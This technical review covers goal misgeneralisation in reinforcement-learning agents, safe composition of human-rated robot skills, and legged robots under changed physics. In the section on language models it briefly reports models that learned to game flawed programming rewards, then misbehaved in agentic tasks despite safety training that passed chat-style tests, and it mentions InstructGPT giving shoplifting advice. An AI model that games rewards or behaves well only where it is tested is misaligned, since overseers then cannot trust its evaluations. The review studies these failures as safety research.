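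Developers can tell the last two cases apart by running the reward model on clips from the new room. If it gives the crossing a low score, they can use it to train the policy further in that room. If it gives the crossing a high score, they need new ratings before training further.

Published definitions differ on the top row. Langosco and colleagues count any agent that earns little true reward in the new environment while still acting as if it had a goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there, which they provisionally define as needing only a little extra training to do it well. A robot that senses only its position might pass even this test, because a little retraining could teach it a detour around the hazard's new location, but it would fail again the next time someone moved the hazard.

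In HaSD, the diversity reward can outweigh the learned reward's low score for crossing a hazard. A policy that crosses the hazard for this reason is doing what its training reward favours, and the fault is in how the developers weighted the two rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a badly specified goal and a misgeneralised one can also occur together.

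A robot on ice may steer away from a hazard and still slide into it, which is a failure of capability, since its goal was right. Other cases fall between capability failures and goal failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies agents that propose their own targets, calls this division a sensible description of behaviour but notes that the two kinds of failure overlap. Judging a target includes judging whether the agent can reach it. A robot that heads for a gap too narrow for its body has misjudged its abilities and therefore picked a bad target.

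An agent can also pursue the wrong goal in an environment that no one has changed. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which monsters chase the agent, apples earn points and shields destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. It still collected some apples, so its goal was only partly wrong. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. Episodes in the round room last 75 steps, so a robot that runs for an hour could, through its own actions, create situations that no rater saw.

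### Whether the agent really has a goal

One can fairly object that a "goal" is just a way of describing what the agent did. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one, and that several goals may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent's goal, for example, might be to run right or to find a tall wall. If some goal can be found to fit any behaviour, calling a failure goal misgeneralisation adds nothing to saying that the agent did badly.

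Langosco and colleagues answer part of this with a formal test. It compares two explanations of a recorded run $\tau$. One is that the run came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is that it came from a device $d$, a simple fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

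The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation gives its runs a higher probability, on average, than the device explanation does. In a grid world, runs that went directly to the goal's old location had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where lower means more probable. Runs that mostly wandered at random scored 72 and 69, so the device explanation fitted them better and they did not pass the test. The researchers scripted these runs to imitate each kind of failure. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so although the test makes the idea precise, nobody could run it on a robot with a camera.

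A better reason to speak of goals is that doing so lets us predict what an agent will do in untested situations. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to run right or to reach the wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and kept running through it every time, as we would expect if its goal was to run right.

Training in the same experiment used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and on average the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and its critic had therefore learned two different wrong goals, so someone who inspected a robot's value estimates to find its goal could be misled.

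Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested on a larger scale whether agents' choices can be predicted. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had a second goal in a later stage of training. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. They gave each object a score for each agent, using the formula that turns rewards into choices in the Bradley-Terry model, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, even though nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be this consistent.

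Goals from the first stage persisted through the second, even when they were no longer useful. In Brown and Young's model of this, each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed target. In a simplified version with a target of 4, an agent trained only on red crosses ends up with 2 for red and 2 for cross. If earlier training has already given red a value of 3, training on red crosses adds only the remaining 1, split equally between the two features, so red ends at 3.5 and cross at 0.5. Both agents reach red crosses reliably, but in other environments the second will mostly go for red things.

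This might matter for HaSD, which trains the robot on diversity alone before the ratings begin to count. A habit of travelling far could persist despite the ratings meant to restrain it, but no one has tested this. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one training run for each sequence of goals. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices nearly as well, so the order seems to have a fairly small effect.

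Knowing that agents have consistent goals isn't enough to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines usually went for the yellow gem.

Evidence from inside a network also gives qualified support to describing agents as having goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. Changing a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. When the researchers replaced the values in all 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was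 elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

The control was only partial, and the agent did not have one fixed goal, going to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The researchers could predict which with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. A few good runs of a rated skill in a new building are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in the rest of the building. A robot might go around a hazard that is close by but otherwise head for its old destination.

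### Rare rooms that tell the goals apart

In CoinRun, misplacing the coin in 2% of training levels largely corrected the agent's goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when such levels are rarer, and whether they can be found automatically during training.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when the share of distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in use. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

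Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the mix. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at this policy.

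For example, suppose 1% of training rooms have a hazard on the north-east route. A robot that always drives north-east then loses at most 0.01 on average, which is easy to miss among the normal variation in training. If 95% of the rooms where it is deployed have such a hazard and the robot loses at least 0.8 in each, it loses at least 0.76 on average.

The alternative uses a policy's regret, the return it loses compared with the best policy. Let $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ over a mix of levels $\Lambda$. An adversary, which is another part of the training program, chooses the mix on which this regret is highest, and the policy trains to make even that regret small:

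$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

A robot that ignores hazards on the north-east route has high regret in exactly the rooms with a hazard there, so the adversary shows it more of those rooms. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act perfectly in every level and have no regret. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of zero regret on the worst mix of levels, the policy is guaranteed to have regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every other mix, including the one it meets in use. If the policy can't see the whole level, the bound must also include the regret that no policy with its inputs could avoid. For a robot that senses only its position, this unavoidable regret could be large.

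The researchers tested the idea in three small maze games, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0 to 10%, and also trained agents only on distinguishing levels for comparison. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two games, and about 1% in the third. In CoinRun, no more than 2% was enough to prevent this, so developers seem to have no standard share of distinguishing levels to rely on.

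The regret-based methods keep a store of levels and train mostly on those with the highest estimated regret. In the game with cheese in a corner, agents trained with each of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. The most powerful combination used ACCEL, which also makes random edits to the stored levels, and had access to the exact best return for each level. It succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000.

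That last figure is rarely available outside a small game. A more practical version estimates regret as the highest return the agent has ever received in a level minus its current average. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely got a high return by chance in levels with few chests. If it has never opened more than one chest in a level, opening one looks like the best possible result, and the estimated regret is close to zero. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

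The adversary also depends on having distinguishing levels to select. When the training levels included none, the methods failed unless the random edits could create one. A developer who wants a robot to cope with moved hazards therefore needs a simulator that can vary where hazards appear.

Human ratings add a problem that these experiments did not cover. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong there. If a reward model learned from ratings in one room gives no penalty for a hazard in a new place, a robot that crosses the hazard has no measured regret, and the adversary gains nothing by picking that room. Selecting rooms by regret can work well when the reward model is correct, but people still have to rate clips from rooms where the hazards have moved.

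Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried something close to this with a language model as the rater. They trained agents in mazes with the cheese in or near the top right corner and paused training two thirds of the way through. They then recorded 158 runs in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's answers and used it for the rest of the agents' training, back in the original mazes.

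The agents did better with misplaced cheese for seven of the ten sizes of corner region, and no worse for the other three. The method did not help when the cheese was always in the same spot. In those mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese lead to the same place, so even a reward model that can tell the two goals apart cannot correct the agent. This is the best evidence here that ratings from new layouts are not enough by themselves, and that the policy must also practise in mazes where the two goals lead to different places.

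### Asking for help too late

If nobody can anticipate every change, the robot could stop and call a person whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin always at the end of the level. In the test, the coins were in random places, and the agent could hand over any step to a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins.

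The researchers first tried five methods for deciding when the agent should ask for help, all based on how sure it was of its next action. In one, the agent asked for help if the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold set from its training runs. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels, and with all five the agent collected the coin more often than it did alone.

But the agent usually asked for help too late, when it had already missed the coin and reached the far wall. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked better than any of the five signals, probably because some of those requests came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin.

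Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image, where a coin takes up very few pixels. Even then, it did only about as well as asking for help at random.

To see how much room for improvement there was, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than every other method. The program given the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers conclude that the agent's network probably did not represent the coin, since the agent could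 succeed in training by running right without detecting coins.

A robot with a misgeneralised goal could fail in the same way. If it has driven north-east thousands of times, it will have high confidence in its next step even when that step leads into a hazard. An anomaly detector that uses only the robot's position would miss a hazard on familiar floor. A detector that monitors the robot's network would also miss it if the network had learned to ignore hazards. The maze agent's network did track the cheese, so not every network discards such information, but developers would have to check whether theirs does. The robot must also be able to stop safely to ask, which a legged robot can't always do mid-stride.

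### From chat to agentic tasks

Language models show similar failures. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. They describe InstructGPT, which was trained on human ratings and gave detailed advice on shoplifting, as only a possible case of this failure. Its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, and the fault would then lie in the ratings.

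Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) describes a case closer to that of approved skills. Language models learned to exploit flaws in the rewards for programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts made them behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to carry out work. As with the robot, the models were approved in one kind of situation and used in another, and tests that resembled the training did not reveal the problem. But the misbehaviour began with flawed rewards, so this is not an example of a correct reward producing a wrong goal. A language model's instructions can also indicate that it has moved from a chat to a programming task, whereas a robot that senses only its position gets no sign that a hazard has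 moved.

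## Combining approved skills for new tasks

To reuse a robot's approved skills in a new task, a developer can freeze them, so that further training leaves them unchanged, and train only a controller that picks which skill to run. The controller can act only through these skills, so if none of them ever enters a hazard, it seems that no sequence of them could either, even in a task that nobody rated.

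This is the strongest case for carrying approval over to new tasks, but experiments so far have tested it only partly. With rated skills but no information about hazards, HaSD's controller in the round room still incurred more than half the safety cost of a controller with unrated skills. The controllers in COLLIE's tests received penalties for unsafe behaviour, so they didn't have to rely on the skills alone. Lin and Brown tested the idea in six environments and also set out a proof.

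### Raters with different goals and the same hazards

Lin and Brown assume that people who want different things often object to the same dangers. One rater may want the robot in the north-west corner and another in the south-east, but neither wants it to cross a hazard. For a rater with goal $g$, the reward is

$$r(s,a,g) = r_{\text{goal}}(s,a,g) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

where $r_{\text{share}}$ is $-K$ if taking action $a$ in state $s$ is unsafe, and zero otherwise. The ratings reflect only the sum, and the program isn't told any rater's goal.

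The program receives comparisons in batches of 16, and the raters within each batch share the same goal. An encoder network compresses each batch into a code $z$ of four numbers, and a reward model $\hat r(s,a,z)$ uses this code to help predict the raters' choices. Different codes therefore come to represent different goals. One version of the method, Safe-VPL, trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s,z)$ on this reward model using recorded behaviour. The other, Safe-CPL, learns the policy directly from the comparisons.

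The program then freezes the policy and trains a controller on a new task whose reward ignores safety. The controller can pick a new code at every step, and it learns to maximise

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \log p(z),$$

where $Q$ is the expected total task reward and $p(z)$ is high for codes near those that the encoder usually produces. Without the second term, the controller could choose a code unlike any from training, for which the policy might do anything. If $p$ is a normal distribution, a code three standard deviations from the centre has nine times the penalty of a code one standard deviation away. Lin and Brown also rule out anything beyond three. In their tests, a larger $\lambda$ made the agent safer but somewhat worse at its task.

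All the raters were programmed formulas. In Reach, Run and Circle, the agent is a ball that must avoid hazardous patches or stay between walls it can pass through. The other three environments have simulated robots with a speed limit. The table gives each safety cost as a share of the cost for a task-only agent, which learned from the task reward without skills or safety information.

| Environment | Raters' goals | New tasks | Cost with Safe-VPL | Cost with Safe-CPL |
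|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Four corners | Any position | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Run | Speeds of 0 and 5 | Any speed from 0 to 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Circle | Speeds of 0 and 6 | Any speed from 0 to 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | Four directions | 40 directions | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Swimmer | Four directions | 40 directions | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Half-cheetah | Forwards and backwards | Forwards and backwards | 0.4% | 1.8% |

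The average safety penalty was 3% for Safe-VPL and 2% for Safe-CPL. Their task rewards were 0.93 and 0.92, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and an agent trained with the true safety penalty scores 1. These rewards are too high for a robot that kept within the speed limit by hardly moving.

Reach accounts for nearly all of Safe-VPL's remaining safety cost. It is also the only one of the six environments where hazard positions change between episodes, with six hazards placed at random at the start of each. The skills were therefore tested on new layouts, though the same random process generated the layouts in the rated clips. Agents using these skills incurred roughly two to four times the cost of the agent that knew the true penalty, but far less than the task-only agent. This is encouraging evidence that rated skills can respond to a hazard in a new place if hazard positions also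 varied during training.

Each goal required 5,000 batches of ratings, or 80,000 comparisons, so an environment with two goals needed 160,000. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors took, that would take 133 to 222 hours. When Lin and Brown reduced the number of batches, safety declined much more than task reward.

### What a single reward model learns from a crowd

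A simpler approach would be to train one reward model on everybody's ratings and add its scores to the new task's reward. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, this reward model would score every safe run above every unsafe one, provided that

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{goal}}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a run. The right-hand side is the most that two runs can differ on a rater's own goal. If the penalty for one violation is larger than that, every rater prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and the reward model learns what they all agree on.

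The reward model also learns majority preferences that have nothing to do with safety. When raters disagree, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks runs by their Borda count, which is the share of other runs that each one beats, averaged over the raters. Suppose a robot can take a safe northern route, a safe southern route or a route across a hazard. All raters put the hazardous route last, but 80% prefer north and 20% prefer south. The northern route beats the southern one for 80% of raters and the hazardous one for all of them, an average of 0.9. The southern route averages 0.6 and the hazardous one 0. The model therefore learns to favour north as well as to avoid the hazard. If the new task is a delivery to the south, the added scores push the robot north.

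Lin and Brown prove that the ranking follows one group's wishes completely if the group supplies more than a share

$$\frac{n-1}{N+n}$$

of the ratings. Here $n$ is the number of possible runs. For each pair of runs that the crowd disagrees about, one can count the runs that the group ranks between them, and $N$ is the smallest such count. In the example, $n=3$ and $N=0$, so the share is two thirds. This is a sufficient condition, and a smaller majority may be enough. With these three routes, anything over half would do.

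Lin and Brown made one group's data ten times as large as any other group's. They tried adding the rewards with ten different weights, and the average safety cost was 45% of the task-only agent's, compared with 3% to 4% for composed skills. Averaging over ten weights is a harsh test, because it includes weights a developer would reject. With equal groups and a weight of one half, adding the rewards gave an average cost of 5%, and in Run and Circle it was as safe as composing skills and earned more task reward. But someone has to measure safety to find a good weight, and composing skills is meant for cases where no such measure exists.

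When the simulated raters judged safety alone, adding rewards gave an average cost of 1% and a task reward of 1.04, better than composing skills did. So a developer who can ask people about safety separately from their other wishes may not need the more elaborate method of composing skills.

The researchers also ran a small language test in which an agent chose between two replies about pets. One simulated user provided 80% of the ratings. The task-only agent picked a harmful reply 24% of the time, while the agent with composed preferences never did. Each episode was a single choice, so the test did not involve sequences of skills.

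### The premises of the guarantee

Lin and Brown argue that a skill that is optimal for its learned reward produces only safe behaviour wherever safe behaviour is possible. Any sequence of such skills would therefore contain no unsafe step.

Switching from one skill to another doesn't spoil this argument if the skills really are optimal. Suppose that the robot is in a state from which it can still stay safe. An optimal skill takes an action that keeps this possible, and whichever skill the controller picks next does the same from the new state. The argument can be repeated for every step, but it needs four things to be true:

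1. The same combinations of state and action are unsafe in use as in training.
2. The raters agree about which combinations are unsafe, and none of them would accept a violation for the sake of a goal.
3. Every skill is close to optimal in every state where the controller might start it.
4. The dynamics have not changed.

A further result allows for imperfect skills. If each skill's expected total reward is within $\delta$ of the best possible and the controller runs at most $m$ skills in an episode, the expected number of violations is at most $m\delta/K$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 10$, running one skill gives a bound of 0.05 violations per episode, but running 200 skills raises it to 10. The bound is weak for a controller that can switch at every step. It also treats $\delta$ as fixed for each skill, but a skill that does well from its usual starting points may do much worse from where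 another skill leaves the robot.

Each kind of change between training and use threatens particular premises.

| What changes | Premise at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The skills are near optimal | The robot starts on its side |
| Layout that the robot can't sense | The same combinations are unsafe | A hazard moves to coordinates that used to be safe |
| Layout that the robot can sense | The skills are near optimal | Hazards are closer together than in any training room |
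| Observation | The skills are near optimal | A dusty lidar makes a hazard seem further away |
| Dynamics | The dynamics and the unsafe combinations stay the same | Braking that worked on a dry floor fails on ice |
| Task | The skills are near optimal | The controller joins two skills that training never joined |
| Users | The raters agree | Hospital staff object to a speed that the raters accepted |

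The argument that approved skills stay safe is more convincing for new tasks than for new buildings, because a new task doesn't change the physics or the hazards.

### Where the agreement can fail

The premise about agreement was only partly true even in Lin and Brown's simulations. In Run, a clip lasts 64 steps and the goal is worth at most 1 per step, so the theorem requires a penalty above 128. Lin and Brown used 10 because larger penalties interfered with the agents' exploration. Suppose one clip stays between the walls but earns an average of 0.3 per step for its speed, for a total of 19.2. Another averages 0.9 but spends one step outside the walls, for a total of $57.6 - 10 = 47.6$. The simulated rater prefers the second clip. The finished agents in Run still had no violations, probably because they could reach the right speed without leaving the corridor. In tasks where a safe route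 takes much longer, a penalty this small might not prevent violations.

When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, safety costs rose with the share of flipped labels, while task reward hardly changed. A developer who monitored only task reward would not notice that the ratings had become too noisy to keep the robot safe.

Spreading the same number of comparisons over smaller batches also made the agents less safe. A small batch may contain two unsafe clips and no safe one, so the encoder can wrongly treat the less dangerous clip as a goal because it was preferred. The program then turns that clip's behaviour into a skill.

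In the main tests, every group of raters judged the same clips, whereas people in a large crowd would mostly see different ones. When the groups rated different clips, with the same total number of comparisons, Safe-CPL's average cost rose from 2% to 10% of the task-only agent's, and Safe-VPL's rose from 2% to 3%. Safe-CPL's cost therefore increased fivefold in what may be the more realistic condition, although Lin and Brown describe the loss of safety as slight.

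Real raters may also disagree about what is unsafe. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant describe safety labels for language models as generally confusing and lacking a clear ground truth. A patch of lava is less ambiguous than a conversation, but people could reasonably differ over how close to a staircase a robot should drive. Lin and Brown point out that when raters agree on what counts as a hazard but tolerate different amounts of exposure to it, the only standard they all share is the most permissive one. If one rater accepts a single step in a hazard and another accepts five, the consensus rules out only runs with more than five.

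### A fast run and a sharp turn

Suppose that a tall robot has its centre of mass 1 metre above the floor and its feet reach 0.2 metres to either side. If it behaves like a rigid body, it tips over in a turn when its sideways acceleration exceeds

$$9.8 \times \frac{0.2}{1} = 1.96 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The sideways acceleration in a turn is $v^2/r$, where $v$ is the speed and $r$ the radius. Raters correctly approve two skills. One runs straight ahead at 3 metres per second, with no sideways acceleration. The other turns with a radius of 0.6 metres at 1 metre per second, which gives 1.67 m/s², just under the limit.

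A controller then has to get the robot to a doorway around a corner as fast as possible. It runs the first skill up to the corner and switches to the turning skill. If the turning skill keeps its usual radius, the sideways acceleration is $3^2/0.6 = 15$ m/s², more than seven times the limit, and the robot falls.

This case violates the premise that the turning skill is near optimal wherever the controller may start it, even though the floor and the physics are the same and the raters agreed. An optimal turning skill would brake first or take an arc with a radius of at least 4.6 metres, but this one had never started at running speed. The penalty on unfamiliar codes doesn't prevent the fall, because it depends only on the code and both codes are familiar. Only the combination of the turning code with a running robot is new. Lin and Brown's experiments could not have revealed this failure as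 a safety problem, since they counted hazards, walls and speeding but not falls.

Perfect skills can also exceed a limit on total cost when a controller switches between them. Lin and Brown give the example of a two-step task with a limit of 1. One skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and the other a cost of 1 at the second, so each stays within the limit by itself. A controller that runs the first skill and then switches to the second incurs a total cost of 2. Making the controller keep one skill for the whole episode keeps the total within the limit, but gives it much less freedom to solve new tasks.

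### Practising the switches

A robot could learn to turn safely after a run if its training included that sequence. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained skills in sequence, using stated constraints instead of ratings. Each training episode ran three randomly chosen skills for 100 steps each, so a skill regularly began in the state the previous one had left.

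Their simulated robot had two arms and handled a box on a table. The researchers defined five kinds of unsafe state:

- a joint beyond 95% of its range
- a joint moving faster than 10 radians per second
- a contact force on the robot of 100 newtons or more
- a hand moving faster than 2 metres per second
- the box out of the robot's reach

A second network, the safety critic, learned to predict violations. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates

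$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later violations. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a violation is certain in ten steps, the estimate is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Training maximised LSD's reward for distance while holding this estimate below a chosen limit. For the tall robot, a critic of this kind could learn that starting the usual turn at running speed leads to a fall, and training would then change the turn.

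Kim and colleagues tested random sequences in which each skill ran for more or fewer steps than in training, and the share of episodes without a violation stayed almost constant. In episodes longer than those in training, the share fell gradually but remained above 90%. Some decline is to be expected even if the skills are no worse than before. For example, if each skill had a 1% chance of a violation, 97% of episodes with three skills would be free of violations, but only 90% of episodes with ten.

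The researchers then trained controllers to move the box to a target position, turn it to a target orientation, or do both, using rewards that did not include safety. Controllers that used skills learned without the constraints committed a violation in nearly every episode. Those that used the constrained skills were much safer and learned faster, perhaps because they had fewer behaviours to search through. On the project's website, Kim and colleagues suggest that a person could also operate the robot safely by choosing skills live. This assumes that the person's choices don't lead to states that the random sequences missed.

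Stated constraints avoid disagreement among raters, but a constraint that suits one task may not suit another. For example, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint to keep the box within reach rules out throwing it. Constraints also don't make switching between skills safe unless training covers it. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, the limit applies to the expected cost of continuing with one skill, so it doesn't directly cover what happens if a controller changes skills halfway.

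### Rating the sequence

People could also rate the combined behaviour. Wang and colleagues' method, SkiP, collects ratings twice. A simulated kitchen robot learned from 1,202 recordings, half expert demonstrations and half random movement. A simulated rater labelled 120 of the recordings as structured or noisy, and a classifier trained on these labels gave the better recordings more weight when SkiP extracted skills, each a sequence of ten actions.

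For each new task, the rater then compared sequences of several skills, and the controller learned from those comparisons. At the listed settings, each sequence contained five skills, or 50 actions. The rater could therefore see a run followed by a turn, which separate clips of each skill would not show.

The robot had six tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle, some of which combined two or three steps. Most needed 300 to 1,000 new comparisons. On five of the six tasks, SkiP eventually matched a method that had perfect demonstrations and the true reward, whereas skills extracted without the 120 labels solved none. The labels clearly made the skills more useful, but the simulated rater scored only progress towards the goal, and Wang and colleagues did not measure safety. Because each task had its own ratings, the experiment doesn't show whether earlier approval is enough for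 a task that nobody has rated.

### What changed besides the task

Wang and colleagues used the same kitchen throughout their experiments. Kim and colleagues changed how long each skill and each episode lasted, but report no test with a different robot, a heavier box or new constraints. Lin and Brown varied the hazards' positions in Reach, but they had also done so during training, and they kept the speed limits and walls in their other environments the same. In the half-cheetah environment, the tasks were also the same ones the raters had judged.

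None of the three groups reports changing the physics after the skills were learned, so their results are mainly about whether skills remain safe when a controller puts them in a new order. A frozen skill can't adapt to ice or a heavy load, and a controller whose reward ignores safety gets no extra reward for choosing more cautious skills when conditions get worse.

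## Walking robots under changed bodies, terrain and physics

Ice and heavy loads affect a walking robot more than they affect the moving point in the round room. The point is safe if its path misses the hazards, but a walking robot can follow the same path and still fall, because its safety also depends on its weight, its motors and the grip of its feet. A clip shows how the robot moved but not these factors, so raters can't tell how much they would have to change before it fell.

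### How close an approved gait is to failing

A foot grips the floor as long as the ratio of sideways to downward force on it stays below the coefficient of friction. If a leg pushes off at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, that ratio is $\tan\theta$, so a gait that pushes off at up to 20 degrees needs a coefficient of at least 0.36. Suppose raters watch clips of this gait on a rubber floor with a coefficient of 0.8 and on a polished floor with 0.4. The robot has more than twice the grip it needs on the rubber, but only a tenth more than it needs on the polished floor. The two clips look the same because it slips on neither floor, but it would slip on wet tiles with a coefficient of 0.3.

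Added weight can use up a hidden margin in the same way. If a knee motor uses 70% of its maximum torque to hold up a 12 kg robot, holding the same posture with an added 6 kg load takes about 105%, so the knee gives way.

Some skills have less room for error than others. A robot that walks 10% slower is still walking, but a backflip can fail if the robot turns too slowly. In the SRSD experiments by Hussonnois and colleagues, which used simulated labels instead of human ones, the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper learned to do backflips. A robot's time in the air is proportional to its take-off speed, so if weaker motors reduce both the take-off speed and the spin by 10%, the robot completes only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the turn and lands about 70 degrees short.

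Hussonnois and colleagues argue that human guidance during training lets agents keep adjusting to changing situations, unlike demonstrations or constraints fixed beforehand. But this works only while people are still giving feedback, and SRSD collects a fixed number of labels, so those labels would not reflect a motor that wears out a year later.

### Robust control and robust approval

Robust control keeps a robot on its feet when conditions change, but it doesn't guarantee robust approval, which means that raters would still accept what the robot does. Suppose a delivery robot slips on a wet floor and recovers by sidestepping, but knocks over the person next to it. Raters would not approve, even though the robot's control was robust. Another robot is overloaded, so it folds its legs and sits down. It has failed to walk, but raters may well think sitting down was the right thing to do.

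Most experiments with legged robots measure only control, usually as speed, distance or number of falls. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trained a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to run forwards at 2 metres per second. It used domain randomisation, which varies friction, weight, motor strength and other physical quantities in simulation so that the policy learns to cope with the variation. When the ranges were very wide, the real robot still covered most of a 5-metre track, but torque readings from its hips showed that it used more force than it needed. People who knew about the strain might object to it.

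### From a simulator to a real floor

The DrEureka experiment also shows that a high score in simulation can be badly misleading. DrEureka builds on Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes reward functions as code and the program keeps the one whose policy scores highest in simulation. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often raise its simulated score by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so they added safety instructions to the prompt, asking for a steady torso, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits.

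The table gives average results on the real track. GPT-4 wrote the rewards in every row except the last.

| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only (Eureka) | Fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Task and safety instructions | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Task and safety instructions | Very wide ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Task and safety instructions | Narrower ranges chosen by GPT-4 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
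| Designed by people | Ranges chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The Eureka policy didn't walk at all on the real robot. The robot walked once the safety instructions were added, even though the simulated physics was still fixed. Randomising the physics seems to have helped further, but the results varied a lot between trials, so the smaller differences are less certain.

Nobody rated clips in this experiment. The human guidance came as a few sentences about how the robot should move, written before training.

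To set limits for the ranges, the researchers changed one physical quantity at a time, ran an early policy, and recorded the values at which it still succeeded. GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges within these limits. When GPT-4 chose ranges without the limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky, dangerous way, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection. Because the early policy was tested on only one change at a time, its successes don't show whether it could handle combined changes, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor.

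The best policy also maintained its performance on artificial grass, on outdoor pavement and with socks on the robot's feet. Unlike the rated-skill experiments in earlier sections, these tests changed the contact between a real robot's feet and the ground.

Simulation can also be harder than reality. Ma and colleagues trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, which their simulator treated as rigid. The robot stayed on for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the program kept disturbing it, and 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. A loose strap supported the real robot, so the comparison isn't exact.

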